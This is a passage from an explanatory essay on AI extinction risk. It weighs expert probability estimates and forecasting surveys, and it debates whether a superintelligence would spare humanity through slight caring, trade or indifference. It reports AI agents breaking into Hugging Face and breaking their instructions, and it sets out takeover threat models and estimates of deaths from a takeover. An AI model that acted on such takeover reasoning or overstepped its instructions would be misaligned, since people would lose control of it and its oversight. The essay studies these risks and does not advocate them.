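Slow change isn't necessarily safe either. Kulveit and his colleagues describe people losing control through many ordinary business decisions, which could take decades and still end badly. Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would transform the world within months of its arrival, but less reason to think people would still be in charge at the end.

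### Capability and danger

The argument that AI is dangerous depends on AI being capable, having goals its makers didn't intend, and being in a position to act on them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence only about capability, and the models that helped with it did what Alpöge wanted. Alexander's critics and admirers both overlook this distinction when they treat every new AI achievement as another step towards catastrophe.

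In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true because such a threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives, and faster research mainly shortens the time people have to prepare.

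Capability still matters to the argument. Katja Grace accepted that sufficiently capable AI could overpower humanity, and the progress of 2026 makes it harder to believe that such AI is out of reach. That progress also undermines plans that rely on AI staying roughly as it is. But we can't tell from it whether training will give more capable systems the right goals.

Whether AI could take over also depends on which abilities it has. An AI that tried to take power would have to predict how people would react, choose between plans it couldn't rehearse, and notice its own mistakes without anyone scoring its attempts. Those skills are closer to the judgment tasks that November's models failed than to the proofs and programs at which they excel. If models began to do well on judgment tasks, that would be much stronger evidence that AI could take over than proofs of another hundred theorems.

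## How much weight do experts' probability estimates deserve?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Other insiders have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

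Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She is right that it isn't a measurement, but some hunches are better than others, and the question is whether we can tell which.

### What a probability of extinction means

Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. He is a little more confident that AI will kill everyone by 2036 than he would be of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. His figure can't be a frequency, because human extinction has never happened and could happen only once. An airline passenger's chance of dying, by contrast, comes from a long record of flights and crashes.

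A person's probability estimates have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can't give only a 5% chance to a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, because extinction would be such a disaster. But consistent estimates can still be foolish, so we also want to know how well a forecaster's estimates match what happens. This is easy to check for weather forecasters. It should rain on about one in ten of the days when they forecast a 10% chance of rain.

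A common way of scoring forecasts doesn't work for human extinction. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the probability they gave. Someone who gives extinction a probability p gets a penalty of p² if people survive. If people don't survive, nobody is left to impose the penalty of (1 − p)². A forecaster who cared only about the score should therefore answer zero, whatever they believed.

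Survival wouldn't settle much either. Suppose one group gives extinction by 2100 a 3% chance, another gives it 0.4%, and you start out thinking that either group is equally likely to be right. If people are still here in 2101, your confidence in the second group should rise from 50% to only 50.7%:

0.996 / (0.996 + 0.97) ≈ 0.507

An estimate also means little without a time span. A 10% risk per decade, if it stayed constant, would add up to about 54% by 2100, though Hubinger may expect most of the risk in a few critical years. Shendruk changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts the time by more than half.

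### What surveys and panels have found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives some of the most recent figures. In May and June 2026 the institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, rather than how likely it is to cause extinction. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

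It would be useful to combine these figures, weighting each by the chance of slow or rapid progress. An earlier survey asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress had happened. The average expert answered 23%, but that isn't the same as the probability of rapid progress. The institute first reported the answer as a probability and corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

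In the best-known survey, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

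AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four versions of the question got similar answers, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. But in a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million after a larger change in phrasing.

The survey's result also depends on who answered. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (about 14%) took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the 5% estimate is too high, but nobody knows by how much.

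Self-selected audiences give far higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question beforehand, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause. One of them put extinction alone below 10% and added that disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad.

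The table sets these answers beside those from an earlier contest between experts and superforecasters, which the institute described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| When | Who answered | What they were estimating | Time span | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| 2022 | Domain experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
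| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 5% (median) |
| Early 2026 | 59 leaders in existential-risk work | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Published 2026 | Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as in 2023 | None | 40–60% (median) |
| Mid-2026 | AI experts on the institute's panel | Over a tenth of humanity dying within five years because of AI | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
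| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI killing all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

Almost every row reports answers to a different question, so we can't infer a trend from the table. It doesn't show that experts have become five times as worried since 2023.

A survey can also measure how much researchers think about a danger rather than how likely they think it is. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. They concluded in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that, on the whole, the existential threat was not what worried the researchers. But someone can think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation first, because it is already happening.

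Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. The models probably didn't reach this agreement independently. In 18% of their explanations they cited surveys, experts or forecasters, so they were at least partly repeating what people had written. Human experts who have read the same few books and talk mainly to one another have a milder form of this problem, so agreement among a hundred of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who had reached their views independently.

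### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2022 contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can yet say who was right about 2100, but the same people also forecast how fast AI would improve, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI more than the experts did. On average, they gave a 9.7% chance to the advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a reference page that relies partly on a language model for its summaries. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*.

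This is a reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% less weight, but the comparison is flawed because it covers only advances that happened. Someone who predicted that everything would happen soon would score very well. A fair test would also include advances that people expected but that didn't happen. The experts did poorly too, since they thought these advances unlikely.

The superforecasters and experts on the institute's panel are now close on how much AI will matter. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

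Predicting whether an AI will win a mathematics medal takes knowledge of AI. Predicting extinction also takes knowledge of war, disease, government and how people behave in emergencies, so experts who agree about AI progress could still disagree about extinction. AI researchers may not know the main arguments about the risk either. In a small survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them.

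### Why the two camps did not converge

If experts and superforecasters disagree because they haven't heard each other's reasons, their estimates should move closer after a long discussion. The institute tested this in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them debate the evidence. It also asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

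The institute reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close the gap by only about one percentage point.

The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The organisers left out permanent dystopia because they couldn't define it precisely enough to forecast. The estimates therefore largely exclude an outcome that is easier to imagine than extinction, in which people survive in comfort but lose control for good.

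Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a summary of Vox's coverage, attributes most of the gap to two disagreements, one of them about the long-term future. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population and very low well-being, the concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The two groups were much closer about the long run than about this century.

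The other disagreement was over the burden of proof. Sceptics see extinction as an extraordinary event that has never happened, so they think the estimate should start very low and rise only with strong evidence. Concerned participants think that building something more capable than ourselves is dangerous unless somebody shows how to make it safe. With so little direct evidence, estimates stay close to where they start.

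The study had only twenty-two participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. They also met three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Still, the result makes it unlikely that more debate alone would produce agreement.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the two sides disagreed. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now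 and regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the reasons they give on air may not be their real ones. But if this picture is right, the sceptics generally don't rely on the value version of the insignificance objection. They think extinction would matter but probably won't happen.

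The gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore comes more from the two groups' starting points than from differences in what they know. Averaging the two figures gives about 10%, but neither people who share the sceptics' view of the burden of proof nor people who reject it have a reason to adopt that average. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, made the more modest case that both groups might be wrong, but readers can use the figures to see where they themselves stand and ask why. Readers can use Carlsmith's calculation in the same way.

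### Failed predictions of doom

Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. It's natural to see AI doom as the latest of these predictions.

But no list that people can read could include a correct prediction of human extinction. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can come only from places and times that have observers. Our record of failed prophecies would look the same whether our ancestors had been safe all along or extremely lucky.

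Our long survival may be some evidence that the world has been fairly safe, and it goes too far to conclude, as some people do, that it tells us nothing about the risk. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed her own death, but she can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Our survival is weaker evidence about AI, because AI did not exist for nearly all of that time. The selection effect also does not excuse failed prophecies of events that people would have lived to see, such as the return of a messiah in a particular year.

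The record of failed predictions of doom shows that people are drawn to stories about the end and easily become sure of them. That counts against anyone who is certain of doom by a given date. It counts much less against someone who puts the chance of doom at 5%, because that person also expects humanity to survive. The record also isn't evidence about whether training can give an AI the right goals.

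### Forecasts that nothing could refute

If people are alive and well in 2036, Hubinger can say that his 10% allowed for that. Critics can fairly complain that this makes his estimate impossible to refute, but the same is true of the low estimates. If extinction began, a superforecaster who had given it a 0.38% chance could also say that the estimate allowed for it. Rejecting every estimate that can't be refuted would leave us with no view of the risk, not even the view that it is negligible.

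People can test forecasts of smaller disasters sooner. The institute's panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to happen by 2035, so the experts' estimate implies roughly a 31% chance by then.

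The median superforecaster said 70%, more than the experts, so the superforecasters' low figures for extinction can't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. In the panel's written reasons, some forecasters expect early disasters to frighten governments into acting before a much larger one can happen, which suggests one way to hold both views.

Such an event wouldn't decide the argument about extinction. The panel expected it to come most often from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a power cut caused by faulty software would be little evidence of whether a superintelligence would try to take over. To find more relevant questions, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, wrote 75 questions, and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their estimate of extinction by 2100. The questions with answers due in 2030 were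 on average nine times as informative as the AI questions that get the most attention on two forecasting sites. The approach is promising, but the sceptics and the concerned group would still have to agree beforehand on what each answer meant.

### Who gains from the warnings

Hubinger published his post weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people saw it as a blunder or as "fear marketing". Ball thinks, more broadly, that AI companies have spent years promoting the idea that their founders are geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that calling AI deadly flatters them as much as calling it miraculous. He objects more to the assumption that the people who build AI must know best than to the numbers themselves.

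David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspects a different motive. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws that would let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

These charges fit some speakers better than others. Coxon gave up his job. He wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt", and added that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hubinger also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, a statement unlikely to attract investors.

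The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is harder to interpret. Its 1,171 signatories work at the leading AI companies and include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, so sincere people would have good reason to ask for this. But companies already in the lead might also benefit from a slower race. The letter shows that fear of losing control is common inside these companies. It gives no probability and doesn't mention extinction, so it doesn't support any particular estimate.

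Sacks could be right about Amodei's motives and still be wrong about the danger. A rule can protect large companies from competition and also prevent a disaster, as drug regulation may do. A company that wants to sell AI to hospitals and governments also has a strong financial motive to call it safe.

Concern also extends beyond the people who could profit from it. More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). But researchers' views do seem to vary with where they work. In interviews with 25 leading researchers, academics were more sceptical than company staff about explosive growth in AI (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Company staff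 may know more because they see new systems first, or they may have joined these companies because they already expected such growth.

Ball is most persuasive when he asks why skill at building AI should make someone an authority on the fate of humanity. Sincere people can make the same mistake, especially if they have the same friends and read the same things. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. That kind of bias seems a more likely problem than a marketing plot, and it doesn't go away when someone resigns.

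## Would a superintelligence simply leave humans alone?

Someone can expect superintelligence soon, doubt that anybody will give it the right goals, and still think it will leave us alone. Zeljko Svedic's argument for this view goes roughly as follows:

1. Agents come into conflict when they need the same scarce resources.
2. Machines do not need our habitat.
3. Space holds far more energy and raw material than Earth does.
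4. A superintelligence would therefore have nothing to fight us over. Casting ourselves as its enemy is anthropocentric, because it assumes that we would matter to it.

This is the motive version of the insignificance objection. People who hold it deny that AI would have a reason to destroy us, but they can accept that it would be able to.

Writers often make the same point with ants. In World of Weird Things' *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025), a machine becomes self-aware, finds that people matter to it about as much as ants do to us, and withdraws to work on its own projects. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, writes that AI does best in a cold vacuum, away from water, so it would prefer space and have no reason to compete for Earth. But computers are harder to cool in a vacuum, because they can lose heat only by radiating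 it, while data centres on Earth can use air and water.

Stock has another reason for optimism, which is hard to reconcile with his first, that we are beneath an AI's notice. He thinks an AI would keep us as servants because it depends on people for its materials and power, as Richards and colleagues also argue. But then our safety would depend on our being useful, and we might not stay useful. Stock imagines how an AI could exterminate us if it wanted to. It would let people spend a century making everything depend on it, then switch itself off, and 95% of people would die within months. By then robots would be doing all the work humans do now, so the AI would no longer need servants.

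### What happens to ants

The ant comparison can also frighten people. *The Antification Risk*, an online essay, describes builders who pave over an ant colony for a strip mall without feeling anything. On this view, people who imagine a war between humans and machines flatter themselves by assuming we would matter enough to be enemies. One can therefore turn Svedic's charge of anthropocentrism against him, since it is also rather self-important to think that only an enemy could kill us.

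People care equally little about ants on a building site and ants in a remote forest, but the ants on the building site die because somebody wants the land. So we can't use the comparison between humans and ants to judge whether AI would leave us alone unless we also know how much of the world AI would use.

Svedic is right that machines don't need our habitat, but this is not very comforting. Unlike invaders who breathed oxygen, machines would not need to keep the air breathable for themselves. Levin points out in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that electronics can survive in many more climates than people can.

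### Using Earth as well as space

Nate Soares of MIRI answers the argument about space in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and can pursue its goals better with more resources. Such an AI can use both Earth and the rest of the solar system, and it has a reason to use Earth as long as it gets more resources from the planet than it uses up in extracting them.

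An AI could also kill us without touching Earth. To capture most of the Sun's power, it might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the star. Soares says life on Earth would then freeze. It might not, because some of the collectors' waste heat would reach us as infrared, but crops can't grow on infrared.

Soares also recalls, though he has not checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. If so, burning the biosphere would give an AI about as much energy as waiting for ten more days of sunlight, which would matter only to an AI that put no value at all on living things.

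A more likely danger is that an AI that meant to spend nearly all its time in space would ruin Earth first. Its first mines, factories and rockets would presumably be on Earth, because that is where industry already is. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, disagrees with much of Soares's post, but he says in a comment on it that pollution from very fast industrial growth could wreck the climate, which he finds much more plausible than death by Dyson sphere.

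Soares's other reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks it would be easier for an AI to kill us than to watch everyone closely enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman, another researcher who works on AI risk, replied in the same discussion that several superintelligent guards for each human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive. Shulman is probably right about an AI that already controls a vast economy, but one that had only just seized power might not be able to spare the guards. Either AI would have a strong reason to restrict what we could build.

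A superintelligence might want very little and withdraw to its own projects, and even a persistent AI need not want unlimited resources. But this would keep us safe only if every superintelligence ever built wanted little, because a single exception could be enough to kill us. Yudkowsky argues that if an OpenAI model ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

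### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky worked out how little it would cost an AI with a Dyson sphere to leave a gap for Earth. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is the distance d from the Sun to Earth. The area of that sphere is 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The share of sunlight that Earth receives is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

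Earth's radius, R, is about 6,400 km and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 million km, so Earth intercepts roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An AI that left us our sunlight would give up that fraction of the solar energy it could otherwise collect.

Yudkowsky compares this to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77. Arnault could give you $77 without noticing, but he would do it only if he wanted to. In the same way, the solar system is so large that an AI would give up little by sparing us, but that doesn't give it a reason to do so.

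Keeping only our bodies going would take even less energy. Each of us runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing our food would take much more, but still only part of that sunlight. Yudkowsky concludes that the vastness of space hardly matters, because an AI that cared about us could keep us alive with the resources of one planet, and the existence of other planets would not give an indifferent AI a reason to do so.

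Critics of the comparison pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, enough for more than a million gifts of $77. It would have been correct to predict that someone so rich would spare something for the less fortunate. Yudkowsky could reply that Arnault chose those causes himself and still hasn't sent you any money, and that an AI would likewise have countless other uses for its resources. But an AI that we had built and trained on our writing would have a connection to us that Arnault doesn't have to most of the people who might ask him for $77.

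### Whether the AI cares at all

Christiano reaches a different conclusion from Yudkowsky because an AI would give up so little by sparing us. He guesses that killing us would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of the gain would come from speed, because keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month. If the gain is that small, even a faint preference for our survival would outweigh it, and a faint preference for our deaths would matter just as much. So he thinks the argument should be about whether an AI would care at all what happens to us, a question Soares mostly sets aside in his post.

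Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, or on showing respect to gods that hardly anyone believes in. He expects an AI's preferences to be a messy mixture too, and doubts that anyone can confidently rule out a preference that favours the civilisation that built it.

Soares replied that he had meant only to show why a completely indifferent AI would kill us, because many people don't accept even that. He also believes that making an AI care about us even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. An AI might care about something resembling humans and replace us with an improved copy. People who love nature might similarly redesign it, if they had the power, so that wild animals no longer suffered.

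In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that even if a superintelligence wanted to obey us, it would be difficult to give it sensible instructions.

Christiano is right that zero concern for humans is a very specific prediction, and that nobody has good evidence for it. Soares also has a good point that an AI could care about us in a way we would regard as a disaster. In a related exchange with Christiano, he conceded that an AI with more or less random goals might keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

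Today's models offer a little evidence on the question. The agent that vetoed a manipulative email during the attack on Hugging Face showed that an AI can break its instructions and still hold back from mistreating someone. Soares doesn't think the behaviour of current language models is much evidence that they care about people. The veto is slightly better evidence than kind words from a model, because it changed what the agents did. But they gave up very little by not sending the email, and nobody knows whether such restraint would last in a system powerful enough to take over.

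### When a little caring is not enough

Christiano's argument also depends on how an AI weighs one thing against another. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the basket with apples.

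Suppose an AI can reach a billion galaxies and would lose one of them by sparing us. If it values every galaxy equally and places a small value on our survival, it will spare us only if it values our survival more than a whole galaxy. If instead the value it places on galaxies grows with the natural logarithm of the number it has, each extra galaxy matters less to it than the one before. Losing one galaxy in a billion then reduces that value by only about a billionth of a unit, so the AI will spare us even if it values our survival at just two billionths.

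Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant being willing to use a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources on something. He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural. Even people who mostly judge actions by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His answer leaves open whether a trained AI would have such preferences, and we can't work that out from how much sunlight it would give up by sparing Earth.

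Greenblatt also describes circumstances in which real but slight concern would fail to protect us:

- **Impatience.** An AI that badly wanted results now might not accept even a month's delay.
- **Competition.** If several AIs were racing one another and couldn't agree on limits, an AI that slowed down to protect people might lose a large share of the resources to the others.
- **Error.** An AI might never get round to something that mattered so little to it, as people and organisations often don't.

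Competition is Christiano's main worry as well. A few days' delay would barely change the total resources AIs end up with, but it could decide which of them wins a war. An AI might also kill a lot of people while it was still weak, to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to control them. In both cases, it wouldn't have the vast surplus that makes sparing us such a small sacrifice.

Christiano and Greenblatt also suggest that someone else might reward the AI for keeping us alive. It might expect to meet aliens who valued our survival, or suspect that it was in a simulation whose makers would reward kindness. Some philosophers and AI researchers take this further with acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI might store our brain states and sell them to aliens, but the more elaborate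 of these theories have struck him as "mumbojumbo". We know too little about any of these possible benefactors to count on them.

### How many people would die after a takeover

Christiano and Greenblatt have both put numbers on these judgements. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* gives Christiano's estimates as a 22% chance of AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. These estimates imply about a 50% chance that most people would die if AI took over.

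Greenblatt's comment on Soares's post was at first a little more pessimistic. He gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that everyone would die. He later edited it to say he now thought mass death and extinction notably less likely. The table shows both versions beside other estimates.

| Who made the estimate | What happens if AI takes over |
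|---|---|
| Christiano | 50% chance that most people die |
| Greenblatt's comment, first version | 50% chance that over 99% of people die; about 33% that everyone does |
| Greenblatt's comment, after editing | 40% chance that over half of people die; 20% that over 99% do |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 50% of people die on average; 25% chance that everyone does |
| Levin, 2026 | About 89% of people die on average |

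Greenblatt's 2025 estimate is the only one with a detailed breakdown. He gives a 15% chance that industrial growth would kill everyone, and a 4% chance that an AI would do so because it wanted to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. He gives another 5% chance that the takeover itself would kill everyone if industrial growth didn't. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep us alive, and about a 70% chance that this motive would be strong enough to stop industrial growth from killing us.

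Levin objects that people wouldn't wait while the oceans boiled. They would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He therefore expects a conflict with a superintelligence to kill hardly anyone or nearly everyone. He compares this to airline accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the people on board.

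Levin's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill billions by accident and then live peacefully with the rest. But his estimate that 89% of people would die in a takeover, on average, seems to assume that hardly any takeover would kill under 1%. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, an 8% chance of intermediate losses and a 63% chance that under 1% of people die. The 89% follows if a takeover happens in the first two cases and almost never in the third. But people might lose control with few deaths, by handing it over gradually or discovering too late that they couldn't take it back. If some of the 63% consists of takeovers like these, the average is lower than 89%.

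All these figures are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort. But the figures show that someone can take the risk of AI takeover very seriously without sharing MIRI's belief that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

### Would it trade with us?

Even a completely selfish AI might keep us alive if we had something to sell. Optimists often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

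Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make the same amount of either. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each still ends up with 30 of both, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

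However, this calculation compares trade only with no trade, and assumes that both countries keep their people and land either way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, and that the land that feeds and houses that person would earn the AI $100 a day if it were covered in solar panels. The AI gains more from employing the person than from leaving them idle, but it gains most by taking the land.

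Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was sometimes worth less than their hay, and their numbers fell dramatically. Soares observes that the remaining horses are there because some people like having them. Human workers have had more protection, even under cruel masters. Woodhouse points out in *The Slow Way* that lords and slaveholders had to leave serfs and slaves enough to live on and raise children, because production depended on their labour. Sufficiently advanced AI would not need people as workers or even as customers.

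Pessimists argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans, just as we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they are wrong about the reason, which is that we can't tell ants what we want or let them know that we would pay. Ants could do a lot of work that we would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or checking walls for rot. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, so she guesses that it would work for about $5 a day in sugar. For that money it could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

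An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle to trade wouldn't exist. Grace adds that even a creature with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. We would happily put a plate of honey in the garden if all the ants in the house would leave in return. People might similarly agree not to resist an AI's plans if it left them enough to live on.

This is an improvement on the slogan about ants, but we may also have less to offer AI than ants have to offer us. Ants can reach places that we can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people do. Grace accepts this, though she doubts that it must happen as soon as AI becomes powerful. Soares goes further and says that an AI would stop trading with us once it could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner.

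So trade could protect people for as long as an AI needed their work or had reason to fear their resistance. They might use that time to bargain for a permanent share of resources, but they would have to rely on the AI to keep its promise after they could no longer enforce it.

### Surviving without being left alone

Even if Christiano is right that a little kindness would save us, we might not like the result. Greenblatt says that an AI with only a faint wish to keep people alive could boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. It might scan their brains and run them as software, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He thinks that preserving Earth as well would probably take less than a billionth, but still much more than running people as software.

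Svedic's argument is therefore much weaker against disempowerment than against extinction. If it persuaded us that no AI would ever have a reason to kill most of humanity, Christiano's 11% chance of mass death from a takeover would disappear, but his 22% chance of a takeover would not change. He counts all of that 22% towards a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

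The motive version does give us reason to reject stories in which machines hate us or covet our planet for its climate. It also supports part of Christiano's case that many people might survive a takeover, because it shows how little an AI would gain by killing them. But his case also requires the AI to care about us at least slightly, and no argument from our unimportance can show that it would. Even if an AI with no interest in us never set out to harm us, it would have no reason to stop its mines and factories from killing us.

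## Does the absence of visible alien civilisations count against the danger?

An AI that filled Earth with mines and factories, and then kept building in space, would eventually change the Sun's appearance enough for astronomers on other planets to notice. Astronomers on Earth have never seen this happen to another star. According to the evidence version of the insignificance objection, this is a reason to worry less about AI.

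### The argument from the empty sky

The essay *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* combines the Copernican principle with the rule of thumb that steady trends tend to continue. If AI keeps improving until it takes over Earth, the same trend should continue until its activity is visible from far away. We see no such activity from other civilisations, so the essay concludes that something must stop the growth first, unless we are unique.

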